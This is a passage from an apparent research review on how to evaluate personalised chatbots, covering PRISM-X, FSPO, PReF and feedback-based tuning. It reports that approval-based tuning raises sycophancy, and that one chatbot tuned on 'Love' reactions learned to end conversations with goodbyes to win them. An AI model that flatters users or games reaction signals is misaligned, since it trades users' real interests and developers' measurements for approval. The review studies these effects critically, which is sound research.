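The tuned models wrote the longest opening responses, averaging 355 characters, compared with 306 for the generic model and 262 for personalised prompting. The system prompts asked every model for around 50 words, so these differences were large relative to the length of a response. Each additional 100 characters in an opening response was associated with 1.57 times the odds of being the favourite.

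The researchers focused on opening responses because later parts of a conversation can't show whether long answers pleased users or whether users who were already pleased kept talking and so received more text. The opening response avoids this problem because it is complete before the user reacts to it.

They then repeated the main comparisons with length as an additional factor:

| Compared with the generic model | Before length control | After length control |
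|---|---|---|
| Pooled tuning, odds at opening choice | 1.31 | 1.02 |
| Personalised tuning, odds at opening choice | 1.46 | 1.14 |
| Pooled tuning, odds of first rank | 1.60 | 1.19 |
| Personalised tuning, odds of first rank | 1.70 | 1.19 |
| Pooled tuning, rating | +4.33 | +2.54 |
| Personalised tuning, rating | +5.78 | +3.26 |

Length also explains much of the poor result for personalised prompting. After adjusting for length, its disadvantage disappeared in opening choices and first rankings, and shrank from 3.6 to 2.0 points in the ratings.

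After adjusting for length, the personalised model kept a significant advantage over the generic one on all three measures. Kirk and colleagues take this as a sign that individual personalisation does more than lengthen responses. But the pooled model, which has no individual personalisation, also kept an advantage over the generic one in rankings and ratings, so the comparison between the two tuned models is more relevant. The adjustment halves the personalised model's lead over the pooled model in ratings, to 0.7 points, and removes it in first rankings. The personalised model keeps its full lead only at the opening choice.

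Controlling for length can also remove a real benefit to the user, such as when a longer answer is better because it contains a useful example. The adjusted figures show how much of the preference is associated with length, but they do not prove that length misled participants.

Besides length, the researchers examined four traits, which GPT-5.4 scored from 1 to 10 in each response. Specificity means concrete content that fits the user's situation. Sycophancy means excessive agreement, flattery and avoidance of disagreement, while relationship-seeking means acting as a friend or companion instead of a tool. The fourth trait, opinionatedness, had no clear relationship with ratings. Repeated scoring gave very similar results, but this shows only that GPT-5.4's scores are consistent, not that human readers would give the same ones.

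The next table compares the two tuned models with the other two. The last column shows the change in each feature multiplied by that feature's association with the preference rating, holding the other features constant.

| Feature | Change with tuning | Associated change in rating | Rough contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specificity | +0.46 points | +4.88 per point | 2.2 |
| Length of all responses | +297 characters | +0.64 per 100 characters | 1.9 |
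| Sycophancy | +0.50 points | +2.25 per point | 1.1 |
| Relationship-seeking | +0.63 points | +1.11 per point | 0.7 |

The contributions add up to about 6 points, close to the 6.9 points by which the tuned models outscored the other two on average. This calculation is rough because it treats associations as causes. It suggests that more specific answers mattered more than flattery, but that sycophancy and relationship-seeking still accounted for a noticeable part of the gain. These levels were modest, with the personalised model having the highest average for sycophancy, at 3.1 out of 10.

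A preference for these traits may not serve the user well. The Decoder's *AI sycophancy makes people less likely to apologize* reports on experiments that Myra Cheng, Dan Jurafsky and colleagues ran with 2,405 people. A single interaction with a sycophantic model made participants up to 28% less willing to apologise or resolve a conflict, yet people consistently preferred such models.

The Oxford Internet Institute's *Friendly AI chatbots make more mistakes* (2026) reports that when Lujain Ibrahim and colleagues retrained five models to sound warmer, the models made 10% to 30% more mistakes on important topics and became about 40% more likely to agree with users' false beliefs. Versions trained to sound colder were as accurate as the originals.

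PRISM-X participants judged each model after a two-minute conversation, too soon to find out whether its advice was wrong or its reassurance had made a quarrel worse. The results therefore show what people liked in the moment, not how the conversations affected them later. Training on more judgements of this kind would probably reinforce the same traits.

### How stable preferences were after two years

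A model that learns from old ratings is useful only if people still want the same things. At the end of the experiment, participants saw the system string they had written in 2023, and 92% agreed or strongly agreed that it still represented their preferences. When invited to edit it, 46.8% did. Their edits were typically small, averaging 121 single-character insertions, deletions or substitutions.

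This stability is notable because the participants had much more experience with AI by 2025. The share who used language models daily rose from 5.3% in 2023 to 32.3% in 2025, and the share who had never used one fell from 19.4% to 2.1%. The researchers also sorted the preferences in the system strings into 20 topics. Only the wish for guidance that suits the individual user became significantly more common, rising from 42.2% to 49.8% of participants.

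The 92% figure probably overstates how stable preferences are. People who see their own earlier words may find it easier to agree than to reconsider, and many system strings contain broad wishes, such as honesty or politeness, that few people would give up. Someone can also keep the same general principles and still choose differently between two particular responses.

The success of the tuned models is more direct evidence that preferences from 2023 remained useful. But pooled tuning achieved most of that success, so the result is mainly evidence that the preferences people share were stable. It is weaker evidence about whether the differences between individuals lasted.

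Participants also favoured giving their preferences directly over having them inferred. On a scale from 0 to 100 that combined usefulness, comfort and control, methods based on written instructions or ratings of responses averaged 74. Methods that infer preferences from demographics, chat history, psychological traits or physical reactions averaged 53. Tracking physical reactions with a camera scored lowest, at about 36. The personalised model in PRISM-X learned from ratings, one of the two kinds of information that people were most willing to give.

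### How far the results apply

The models were small by current standards. Kirk and colleagues say that their prompting conditions are not competitive with leading systems and that they did not optimise the prompts. Larger models may make better use of a user profile, although participants here rated the 70-billion-parameter version about 6 points lower than the 8-billion-parameter one. These prompts performed poorly with these models, but that doesn't show that tuning is generally better than prompting, especially since shorter responses explain much of the difference.

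The results for the two prompt types are also hard to reconcile. The main text reports average ratings of 52 for the demographic prompt and 59 for the longer profile, but the detailed analysis finds a difference of only 0.9 points, which is not significant, and attributes the larger gap to model size. The experiment therefore offers no firm evidence on how much a richer profile helps.

The sample covers many countries but does not represent the world's population. 42% of participants were born in the UK or the US, about 60% are native English speakers and about 60% have a university degree. Only 14 people were born in Asia outside the Middle East, including three in India and one in China. Of the 49 born in Africa, 47 were born in South Africa. If preferences differ more between cultures than within this group, the benefit of personalisation could be larger for a global population than in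 this experiment.

The willingness-to-pay figures come from bids for subscriptions that were never sold. The instructions described a sale, but the researchers explained in the debriefing that they could not provide any. Some participants also seem to have misunderstood the procedure, because those who correctly answered the practice questions about the price made lower bids. Adjusting for this did not change the differences between the models, so the bids are better evidence of which models people preferred than of how much they would actually pay.

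## Choosing the people, the comparison models and the prompts

PRISM-X called back hundreds of people who had recorded their preferences two years earlier. Few research groups can do this, so most have to recruit participants, learn their preferences and test the adapted model within a single study. Before the study starts, they have to choose whose satisfaction to measure, which models to compare with the personalised one and which prompts to use. These choices largely determine what the study can show.

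### Naming the population

A claim that users prefer a personalised model is incomplete unless it specifies which users. In *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, Wu and Bodhwani (2026) distinguish between claims about a whole population, a country or region, and a subgroup, such as people of one age or religion. A country's average and the average for its older residents are different quantities, even if both come from the same survey.

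A good overall result can hide bad results for the groups within it. In an example from Wu and Bodhwani, two groups of equal size choose between A and B, and 80% of one group prefer A, compared with 20% of the other. A model that swaps the two groups' preferences still predicts the overall 50/50 split exactly, although it is wrong by 60 percentage points for each group. Anyone who wants to claim that a system serves both groups has to recruit enough people from each to report their results separately.

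Quotas should therefore depend on the claim the evaluation is meant to support. A sample that mirrors a national census supports a claim about the national average, but a group that makes up 3% of the country contributes only 15 people to a sample of 500. To support a claim about that group, the evaluator has to recruit more of its members and give each less weight in the overall score. Finer divisions make the numbers smaller still. Kirk and colleagues counted 29 Asian participants among the 530 in PRISM-X, and dividing those by age and gender would leave only a handful in each subgroup.

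Language also limits whom a study represents. In *FSPO*, Singh, Hsu and colleagues (2025) report recruiting evenly across continents, but their questions and responses were in English. Such a study can show what English speakers on several continents like, but it gives little evidence about people who would use a chatbot in Hindi or Portuguese, languages in which the model may also write less well.

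### What diverse participants add

Evaluators usually set quotas by age, gender and country because these are easy to check. But a sample chosen this way, like a set of census-based personas, can match the population's demographics without matching its preferences.

*Personalized Alignment Revisited* (Kang, 2026) studies what variety in preferences contributes to learning. It uses the same formula as Shenfeld and colleagues, in which user i has a personal set of weights, λ_i, on shared components φ_j. Suppose the components are length and formality, and every participant cares twice as much about length as about formality. Their choices all depend on the sum 2φ₁ + φ₂. Another thousand such participants would make the estimate of this sum more precise, but their choices could not separate length from formality. The system would have no basis for predicting the choices of someone who likes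 long answers and dislikes formal ones. One participant with weights of 1 and −1 who answered enough questions would help more than the extra thousand.

Kang's diversity condition generalises this idea. It requires that the users' weights together cover every direction in which a mistake about the components could change some user's best response. The condition holds if the matrix G, the average of λ_i λ_iᵀ over users, has full rank. In the example, G has rank 1 for any number of like-minded participants and rank 2 once the unusual participant joins.

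Kang measures success by regret, the reward a user loses when the model's top response is not the best one for that user. If the condition holds, a simple learning procedure keeps total regret below a fixed limit, however long it runs. If the condition fails, total regret grows at least as fast as the logarithm of the number of interactions, according to a second theorem.

These results rest on the strong assumptions that the set of users is fixed and finite, that their choices follow the Bradley-Terry formula or its extension to more than two options, and that for every prompt, each user's best response beats the second-best by some minimum margin. Kang tested the theory only on simulated users who satisfy these assumptions, and the main experiment used ten users and one randomly generated problem.

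The claim that diversity is necessary is less secure than the claim that it is sufficient. The proof sketch of necessity relies on two possible sets of rewards that are almost the same but have different best responses. The minimum margin seems to rule this out, because two sets that differ everywhere by less than half the margin must have the same best response. Diversity is also not a stated assumption of Kang's theorem about learning from stored data, which is the usual situation in an evaluation.

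The theory also concerns how fast a system learns, and it does not give a number of people to recruit for a test. It is a reason to check directly whether preferences vary, for example with a short pilot in which everyone judges the same few pairs. If nearly all participants agree, recruiting more people from the same source will add little information about personalisation. But selecting only people who disagree would exaggerate the average benefit, just as removing the prompts on which simulated users agree does.

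### Comparison models

Dong, Hu and colleagues observe in *When Personalization Meets Reality* (2025) that the field has no standard methods for assessing personalised preference learning. Published results also conflict. Kang contrasts studies in which personalised methods win with *The Reward Model Selection Crisis in Personalized Alignment* (2025), which found that non-personalised baselines often did as well or better. A personalised model's win means little unless we know which model it beat, because each comparison tests a different claim.

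| Opponent of the personalised model | Question it answers | What must be the same | What a tie would suggest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generic model | Does any adaptation help? | Starting model, instructions on length and format | People gain nothing from the adaptation |
| Pooled tuning | Does individual adaptation help? | Starting model, preference data, training method | One tuned model serves people as well |
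| User context in the prompt | Is training needed? | Starting model, information about the user | A prompt is enough |
| Model adapted to a different user | Is it this person's data that helps? | Method, amount of data, topics | Anyone's data would have done |

PRISM-X included every opponent in the table except a model adapted to a different user.

The pooled model should learn from the same choices as the personalised one. If a method adapts to 40 participants using 15 choices from each, the pooled model should train on those 600 choices with the names removed. Otherwise the personalised model might do better only because it had newer data, or data from people more like the participants.

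A prompted model also needs the same information about the user as the method it is compared with. In a test on PRISM profiles, Shenfeld and colleagues compared PReF, their reward factorisation method, with system prompts that PRISM participants had written for themselves. An LLM judge preferred the prompted responses to non-personalised ones 61.9% of the time. PReF's responses won 76.7% of the time after five choices per user and 80.2% after ten. But persona simulators made those choices after reading each participant's full profile, so PReF may have received information that the written prompts lacked. Putting the same five or ten choices into a prompt would have better tested whether training is needed.

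### The wrong-user control

A personalised model might outperform even a fair pooled model simply because it has additional material, such as extra prompt text or a user embedding, which could improve responses whatever it contains. A wrong-user control tests for this by replacing that material with another person's. Participants then compare a response adapted to them with one that the same system adapted to someone else.

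*From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026), a study of sycophancy, runs the same 3,298 test cases with no user profile, with the matching profile and with a mismatched one. The difference between the results with no profile and with a mismatched one is the effect of having any profile, while comparing the mismatched and matching profiles isolates the effect of having the right one.

The control is flawed when the data are a person's own history. *Not Your Diary, Just Your Topic* (2026) points out that another user's history differs in subject matter as well as preferences. Suppose a model answers a keen cook's questions better because her history contains recipes. Replacing that history with a programmer's will make its answers about cooking worse, even if the model learned nothing about her taste.

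*Less Is Personal* (2026) uses content-matched replacement, which swaps a user's record for another user's record on similar content. It also uses looser controls, including swapping the whole profile. Human judges, who don't know which condition produced each response, decide separately whether it does the task, whether it suits the user's style and which response they prefer overall. Asking these questions separately helps distinguish a response that is better for everybody from one that suits a particular user. Matching is never perfect, and the paper cautions that its comparisons do not identify a causal effect of user identity.

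A study that collects its own data can solve this more easily by having everybody judge the same pairs during adaptation. Any two participants' data then differ only in their choices, so the swap doesn't change the topic.

The same kind of swap can test a judge. In *UXBench Pro* (2026), a benchmark for personalised conversations, evaluators who knew nothing about the user preferred the response written without a profile in 62.5% of comparisons. This fell to 54.8%, still a slight majority, when they saw the user's true profile. Scrambling the profile removed 57% of this shift. *UXBench Pro* reasonably treats the result as evidence that the match between user and profile matters, but the other 43% of the shift remained when the profile was wrong.

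Beating the wrong-user control is easier than beating pooled tuning. Suppose again that 70 of 100 people always want long answers and 30 always want short ones. A personalised system that identifies each person's preference correctly 65% of the time satisfies 65% of people. When people's data is swapped at random, it satisfies about 52%, so the system has clearly learned something about individuals. Yet a pooled model that gives everyone long answers satisfies 70%. A study therefore needs the pooled model as well as the control to tell whether using personal data is worthwhile.

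Wrong profiles can also make the personalised model look better than it is, since a response that asks a childless participant about her son will lose to almost any alternative. Including the generic model in the same study is therefore useful for checking whether the right profile improves responses or only avoids the harm done by a wrong one.

### Separating adaptation from testing

If people judge a model on the same prompts it adapted to, a good result may only show that it has memorised their answers. To avoid this, Shenfeld and colleagues divided their simulated data into four parts. They trained the shared components on the first part. The validation part had the same users but new prompts. The calibration part had new users and familiar prompts, and the system learned each new user's weights from their choices on those prompts. The test part had both new users and new prompts.

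Each conversation or topic should be used either for adaptation or for the test, not both. If a participant rates two answers about a trip to Rome during adaptation and two more from the same conversation in the test, the system can score well by reusing her views on Rome. Researchers may choose adaptation questions that reveal as much as possible about a person, but they should draw test prompts at random from the requests that the claim covers.

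Evaluators also have to decide whether participants should be new to the system, because a method could work well for new users and poorly for existing ones, or the reverse. PRISM-X participants had contributed to the training data, so the experiment tested the benefit to people whose preferences the developer already had on record. A study that recruits people with no history on the system and adapts to a few of their answers tests how well the system serves new users.

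### Set prompts, people's own prompts and people's own accounts

With set prompts, all participants judge answers to the same requests, which shows where they disagree. Researchers can also prepare the responses in advance. Singh and colleagues did this for every combination of choices a participant might make during adaptation, so participants didn't have to wait between the two stages of a session.

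The choice of prompts affects how much personalisation can help. Singh and colleagues considered many of PRISM's prompts too political or too unlike ordinary requests, and preferred questions such as what to do at the weekend in San Francisco or which podcast to try. The answers depend heavily on personal taste, whereas a study that asked for the boiling point of water would find almost no benefit from personalisation. *UXBench Pro* found personalisation most useful when the right response depends on the user and the conversation has not yet revealed what the user wants.

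Participants' own prompts are closer to ordinary use and let them judge answers to questions they care about. But each person then judges different responses, so it is hard to tell whether two people differ in taste or just asked different things. The wrong-user control is also harder to match. A reasonable compromise is to use set prompts for comparing people and participants' own prompts for estimating the benefit in use, and to report the two separately.

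Neither kind shows how a commercial chatbot behaves after months of contact with its user. Wang, Ho and Koyejo (2025), in *The inadequacy of offline large language model evaluations*, compared two ways of testing the same models. In an offline evaluation, researchers send each prompt through a programming interface to a model with no memory of any user. In a field evaluation, people enter the same prompts through their own accounts.

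The researchers recruited 400 ChatGPT users and 400 Gemini users in the United States, with equal numbers of Black women, Black men, White women and White men. Participants logged in, pasted in 13 prompts one by one and copied the responses into a survey. Nine prompts asked for recommendations, such as films or restaurants, and four came from benchmarks of knowledge and ethics. The researchers used only 13 prompts because people dropped out of longer surveys in the pilot.

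Responses from people's accounts varied more than offline responses on all nine recommendation prompts. When asked to recommend companies, the models named Tesla in 93% of offline responses and 35% of responses from people's accounts. They named Patagonia in 91% and 37%, respectively. On one medical question, the responses from people's accounts included all four answer options. Wang and colleagues had deliberately picked benchmark questions on which offline answers already varied, so this result does not show how often personalisation changes a factual answer.

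They also tried three kinds of simulated user offline. Two added strangers' past conversations to the prompt, one choosing them at random and the other by relevance, and the third added a written profile. Profiles tended to produce the most varied recommendations, often more varied than those in the field. That extra variety may be unrealistic, because a profile can push the model towards suggestions that the real user would never receive.

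The study measured how responses vary, and participants did not say whether they liked them. Some of the variation may come from differences between the consumer apps and the programming interface, such as hidden instructions or access to a user's location. To test satisfaction, each person could enter the same prompt in their account twice, once with memory on and once with it off, and then choose between the responses. Software would have to collect and shuffle the responses, or participants would know which one was produced with memory on.

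Own-account tests are also limited because the company controls how its system uses a person's history, so outside researchers cannot train a pooled model on the same data or swap two users' histories. They can test whether memory helps, but not whether a well-tuned pooled model would do as well. Wang and colleagues want companies to explain how their personalisation works and to give researchers access to anonymised or realistic synthetic profiles.

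### FSPO: fifty people and no pooled opponent

Two small studies show how much the results depend on the comparison model. Few-shot preference optimisation (FSPO) puts a handful of a user's earlier choices into the prompt and trains the model to favour the response that the same user would pick next. Singh and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model this way on choices made by persona simulators, then tested whether it could adapt to real people.

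The FSPO study recruited 50 participants through Prolific, a platform for paid online studies. Each participant first chose between two responses to each of nine questions, and the model received these choices as examples. The participant then compared two responses to each of 11 new questions, one from FSPO and one from a comparison model, shown in random order. FSPO won 68.2% of comparisons with the base model and 72.3% of those with a supervised model trained to imitate varied responses from the preference data.

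To control for length and format, the researchers told the base model to write about 250 words, the average for FSPO, in paragraphs without special formatting. They also made sure that two competing responses contained the same number of viewpoints. This prevents a response from winning just because it is more direct, but it may also handicap the generic model, since offering several options is a sensible way to answer when a system has no information about the user.

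It is less clear whom the participants represent. The main text describes an even split by gender and continent, while the appendix reports no filtering and a sample with the same makeup as Prolific's membership. Even if the 50 participants were split equally across five or six continents, there would be ten or fewer from each.

The more serious gap is in the choice of opponents. On synthetic users, Singh and colleagues compared several methods with the base model, and GPT-4o judged the responses with the persona in view:

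| Method | Win rate over base model, synthetic users | Win rate over base model, real people |
|---|---|---|
| User's choices in the prompt, no training | 63.2% | not tested |
| Variational preference learning (VPL) | 67.3% | not tested |
| Pooled tuning | 72.4% | not tested |
| FSPO | 82.6% | 68.2% |
| True persona in the prompt | 90.9% | not applicable |

The pooled model used IPO, a relative of DPO that Singh and colleagues also used for FSPO, but it received no examples of the individual's choices. On synthetic users, FSPO scored 33 points above an even split and the pooled model scored 22 points above it, so about two thirds of the gain required no knowledge of the individual.

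That share is unknown for the 50 real participants. If pooled tuning had beaten the base model in 55% of comparisons, most of FSPO's advantage would come from adapting to individuals, whereas if it had won 68%, adapting to individuals would have added nothing. The comparison with the supervised model doesn't settle this, because that model was never trained on which responses people prefer. It may even have been a weaker opponent than the base model, since FSPO beat it more often. The human study therefore shows that people liked FSPO's responses more than those of two models without preference tuning on this data, but it doesn't show that they liked them because the responses suited them personally.

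Singh and colleagues offer other evidence from real people. On PRISM, FSPO predicted which response a participant had preferred in 82.8% of cases, compared with 61.7% for pooled IPO. The difference is large, and pooled IPO is the right comparison model. But this tests predictions about existing responses, not the quality of the responses that FSPO writes. They also do not report whether a participant's examples and test choices could come from the same conversation, which would make prediction easier.

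### PReF: twenty-eight people of one kind

In Shenfeld and colleagues' trial, responses adapted by PReF beat GPT-4o's default responses 67% of the time. The trial has the same gap and a narrower population. Its 28 volunteers were graduate students and postdoctoral researchers at Harvard and MIT, mostly in science and engineering. They would be a suitable sample for a claim about that group, but the trial offers no evidence about older people, people with less education or people who rarely use language models.

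The study used each volunteer's first 15 questions to learn that person's weights and the last 15 for testing. An algorithm picked the first 15 to reveal as much as possible about the weights, and the last 15 were selected at random. No question appeared twice, and volunteers did not know that the two halves served different purposes. They could choose neither response, which counted as a tie.

The researchers could not retrain GPT-4o, so they adapted its output. GPT-4o wrote a default answer and then revised it many times, each time to fit a random pair of traits, such as formal and concise. PReF picked the revision that scored highest under the volunteer's learned weights. Starting from the default answer kept the content of the two responses similar. But only the personalised response had been revised, and revision alone might please people whatever their tastes.

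Of the 25 volunteers in the published breakdown, some preferred the adapted response almost every time and others were close to indifferent. Shenfeld and colleagues suggest that their small set of traits may have included none that mattered to the second group.

The trial with volunteers did not compare PReF with a pooled reward model, so it also cannot rule out that most of these young scientists share a taste for, say, concise and serious answers, and that PReF learned the same preference 28 times. Shenfeld and colleagues did make this comparison on simulated users. PReF's win rate was about 10 points higher than the pooled model's on PRISM profiles and more than 25 points higher on users with two assigned traits.

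PReF only selects from a set of finished revisions, so controls would have been easy to add. For each volunteer, the researchers could have fitted one common set of weights to the 405 learning choices of the other 27 people and used it to select a revision from the same set. They could also have created a wrong-user control by selecting with the weights of another randomly chosen volunteer. Neither control would have needed a new model, although the volunteers would have had more responses to judge.

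## Collecting judgements that reflect what people want

The FSPO and PReF trials both asked people to choose between two written responses. An evaluator can also ask people to rank, rate or price responses, or watch what they do. These methods measure different things and fail in different ways.

### Five ways to record a preference

| Format | What it measures | Cost | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
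| Pick one | Which of the responses shown is best | One quick decision | Gives no size of the gap, and the best of a bad set still wins |
| Rank all | The full order | More comparisons, including between middling responses | Forces an order on responses that seem equal |
| Rate on a scale | How good each response is and how far apart they are | One judgement per response | People use the same scale differently |
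| Pay or trade | What someone would give up for a system | Instructions and practice questions | Bids depend on income and on understanding the rules |
| Observe behaviour | What people do with a system | No extra effort from the participant | One action can have several explanations |

Picking one response out of four yields three preference pairs, because the winner beats each of the others. A full ranking yields six. The pairs are not independent, though, since one careless click when picking a winner can make all three wrong.

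Ratings can pick up smaller differences than choices can. In PRISM-X, only the ratings clearly separated the two tuned models. The design of the scale also matters. In the original PRISM study, Kirk and colleagues had participants move a slider between "Terrible" and "Perfect" and hid the underlying number so that participants would not fixate on particular values.

Money is a convenient common unit, but a dollar means less to a rich participant than to a poor one. An evaluator could instead ask how many extra seconds someone would wait for the better answer, although patience varies too. Behaviour is the hardest measure to interpret, and in PRISM-X it often didn't match people's stated favourites.

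A choice followed by a rating is sensible for most studies. The choice is easy to make, and the rating shows whether the chosen option was good or only better than the others.

### Recorded pairs and live responses

Evaluators also have to choose between recorded pairs of responses, as in tests of accuracy on held-out choices, and live responses, which the adapted model writes for the person to judge. Researchers can reuse recorded pairs for every new method at almost no cost, but they have to collect new live judgements for each system.

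Recorded pairs cover only the differences between the responses that were collected. In PRISM, participants first compared responses from up to four models, then continued the conversation with their favourite, so every later comparison was between two samples from that one model. If a personalised model learns to write unlike any of the recorded responses, we can't tell from the recorded choices whether its user would like it.

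Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025), in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, measured how narrow the range of model responses can be. They asked 15,000 people in the US, France, Italy, Brazil and India to choose among four responses to everyday prompts. Three responses expressed different values, such as traditional, secular or balanced ones, and the fourth was a default answer from Llama. Preferences varied widely in every country. But when 21 language models answered the same prompts in English, almost all their responses leaned towards secular values and self-expression. Four ordinary samples from one model included a traditional response only 15% of the time on average.

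Suppose a grieving user wants a reference to her faith, but all four responses she is shown are secular. She picks the one she dislikes least, and the dataset records her choice as a preference for secular condolences.

To fix this, Zhang and colleagues have a model write all four responses together and instruct it to represent diverse values. This raised the share of sets with a traditional response to 60%. To test whether the change helps training, they had GPT-4o label pairs according to a chosen value and then judge the trained models. Models trained on ordinary samples rarely beat the original by much, but those trained on the varied samples won about 70% to 90% of comparisons. Because GPT-4o did both the labelling and the judging, this shows what a model can learn from the data but not whether people like the result.

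Live responses can also leave out what a user wants. If the generic, pooled and personalised models all write secular condolences, a user who wants religious ones can't express that preference by choosing among them. Participants therefore need an option to reject every response and say what is missing.

### Community Alignment

Zhang and colleagues used their sampling method to build Community Alignment, a public dataset that links each choice to an anonymous annotator. The table compares it with PRISM and with HH, an older public dataset about helpfulness and harmlessness.

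| | HH | PRISM | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparisons | 169,352 | 27,172 | 233,319 |
| Annotators | 115 | 1,500 | 3,603 |
| Choices linked to individuals | No | Yes | Yes |
| Median comparisons per annotator | Unknown | 19 | 67 |
| Comparisons not in English | 0% | 1% | 66% |
| Annotators per prompt | 1 | 1 | At least 10 for 2,582 prompts |
| Written reasons | None | Per conversation | For 44% of comparisons |

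In conversations of two to four turns, annotators chose among four responses to each prompt. Some prompts were shared across annotators, and others were the annotators' own. A typical person made 67 comparisons, so an evaluator can use 40 for adaptation and 27 for testing. Annotators' choices on the shared prompts also show where people disagree.

The written reasons help explain such disagreements. One annotator preferred a response for its "measured advice" and for recognising that children develop at their own pace. Without this explanation, a model might have linked the choice to length or tone.

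The dataset is less suitable for estimating how much personalisation would help in everyday use. In the opening turn, three of the four responses came from the varied sampling method, so people probably disagree about them more often than they would about ordinary responses. The annotators were trained workers from a data-labelling platform, paid $28 to $90 an hour, and many of their prompts were not their own questions. No annotator judged a model adapted to their own choices, so a live test would need to recruit new participants or bring back the original ones.

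### Answers that may not express a preference

Every format described so far assumes that people have a preference to report. *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) argues that they often don't. It draws on survey research going back to 1964, when the political scientist Philip Converse found that many people gave almost random answers to the same political question asked months apart.

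A non-attitude is an answer from someone who has no real view and replies only because the task requires it. One PRISM participant rated the same polite reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions.

A constructed preference is one that people assemble on the spot from whatever considerations come to mind. One participant scored the same neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model at 87 points on one occasion and 54 on another, perhaps because it seemed balanced one time and evasive the other. The way a question is asked can also change the preference people express. In classic experiments, people chose A over B but rated B higher.

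A measurement artefact comes from the task, not the person's taste. In one case, a chatbot response only repeated the user's question, and the same participant gave it two scores, 1 and 47. The participant probably didn't read the response properly when giving the higher score.

Such answers are a particular problem for personalisation because a system that learns from 15 answers per person can easily mistake them for individual taste.

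Ghafouri and colleagues propose four checks:

- Ask the same question again later. A large change suggests a non-attitude.
- Ask it in different words. A change suggests that the person constructed the answer from the wording.
- Swap the order of the responses. A change suggests that the person is taking a shortcut, such as picking whatever comes first.
- Ask several questions about the same underlying value and compare the answers. Unrelated answers suggest that the person has no settled position.

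None of these checks can detect participants who consistently interpret the question differently from one another. If one participant takes "helpful" to mean informative and another takes it to mean comforting, both can pass every check while answering different questions. Interviews or written reasons for each judgement are more likely to reveal the difference.

The evidence on how often people give answers that don't reflect a real preference is weaker than the examples suggest. Ghafouri and colleagues searched PRISM for near-identical items that the same person had scored at least 15 points apart, and found 136 among 683 candidate pairs (19.9%). Their robustness check used the same similarity threshold but covered 43,933 pairs and gave a rate of 54.9%, a difference they do not explain. Only 65 of the 136 pairs had identical prompts and responses, so some participants may have reacted to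 real differences. Even identical responses can reasonably get different scores, because PRISM participants saw several responses side by side in the opening turn, and a plain greeting looks better next to a broken answer than next to a warm one.

The researchers then classified 44 exact repeats by hand and counted 25 non-attitudes, 14 constructed preferences, four artefacts and one genuine but unsettled preference. They had selected all 44 for inconsistency, so these figures don't show how common non-attitudes are among ratings in general. Eighteen of the 44 were greetings, thanks and similar exchanges, which an evaluator can leave out.

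The second dataset, PluriHarms, contains ratings of how harmful prompts are, on a scale from 0 to 100. When two prompts made the same request in different words, 16.7% of the paired ratings differed by more than 30 points, but 70.8% were within 15.

Removing the most inconsistent annotators changed the majority verdict on 18.6% of PluriHarms prompts. However, the analysis counted people as inconsistent if their ratings varied a lot within a theme such as privacy, compared with random groups of their own ratings. This measure would also count someone who carefully distinguishes mild requests from serious ones as inconsistent, but not someone who rates the whole theme as very harmful. This may partly explain why the more consistent annotators gave harm ratings about 13 points higher on average.

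There is also evidence that some preferences last. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that people often have stable views when one response is clearly better. In PRISM-X, most participants still endorsed their two-year-old instructions, and models trained on their old ratings did well, which would be unlikely if most of those ratings reflected no real preference. But this mainly shows that broad, shared preferences last, so each study has to check whether the answers to its own questions are stable. It should also let participants say that they have no preference.

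### Clicks, reactions and follow-up messages

Companies with deployed chatbots can collect feedback from millions of people using them for their own purposes, but those who respond are a small and unusual group. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports that about 0.1% of messages from Meta's chatbot receive a "Love" reaction. These reactions are concentrated in companionship, recommendations and personal writing, and often come at the end of a friendly conversation.

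Suppose 800 of 1,000 responses satisfy their users. If 1% of satisfied users click thumbs-up and 10% of dissatisfied users click thumbs-down, the company gets eight thumbs-up and 20 thumbs-down. Only 29% of the feedback is positive, although 80% of the responses satisfied their users.

*Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback* (2026) tests a statistical correction for this bias on simulated feedback. The correction's estimates came within 4 to 13 percentage points of the true satisfaction rate when it used information about how often each type of click occurs. Versions with little prior information missed by 22 to 33 points. Collecting more clicks is therefore not enough, and a company would do better to also survey a random sample of users, including those who never click.

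Optimising for reactions can also change what they measure. Han and colleagues trained a reward model to predict Love reactions and used it, along with rewards for helpfulness and safety, to tune a chatbot. They then ran an A/B test, randomly assigning users to different versions of the chatbot. The most heavily tuned version received 28% more Love reactions, or roughly 1,280 per million messages instead of 1,000, but its helpfulness score fell by 16%. The tuned versions asked about half as many follow-up questions, and the share of responses containing "bye" rose from 0.7% to 2.8% in the most heavily tuned one. Because people often react to a warm goodbye, the tuning had rewarded goodbyes, and the model sometimes ended conversations for no reason.

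A milder version gained 9.7% (p = 0.034). The p-value calculation treats every message as independent, although Han and colleagues assigned users, not individual messages, to the versions. If a few enthusiastic users produced many of the reactions, the true uncertainty is larger and this gain may not be significant.

*CharacterFlywheel* (2026), a study of a deployed chatbot, describes similar problems with thumbs-up clicks. Users rarely give a thumbs-up to a useful clarifying question, but often give one to the final answer or a polite farewell. The share of positive clicks also varies between uses such as romantic role-play and image generation, so a reward model can predict clicks well from the type of conversation instead of the quality of the answer. The developers stopped optimising directly for these signals and used them only as an additional score when ranking candidate responses.

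Follow-up messages are much more common and contain more detail. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, studied conversations from WildChat, a public log of chats with GPT models. In 30 of 34 randomly chosen conversations, the user's second message contained feedback on the first response. Most feedback in the logs was negative, such as a correction or a rephrased request. Praise was rare and sometimes rewarded the model for complying with a request it should have refused. Feedback is also hard to detect automatically. When GPT-4o-mini labelled whole conversations, it detected only 36% of the messages that people had identified as feedback.

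Some of this feedback is especially relevant to personalisation. *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend, 2026) describes a user who asks for a pasta recipe and then says it should be vegan. The correction is useful for that person but shouldn't change the recipe for everyone. A language model judged that only 47.9% of the complaints collected for the paper should affect answers to all users. Some of the rest may have contained nothing a model could act on, so they can't all be assumed to be matters of taste.

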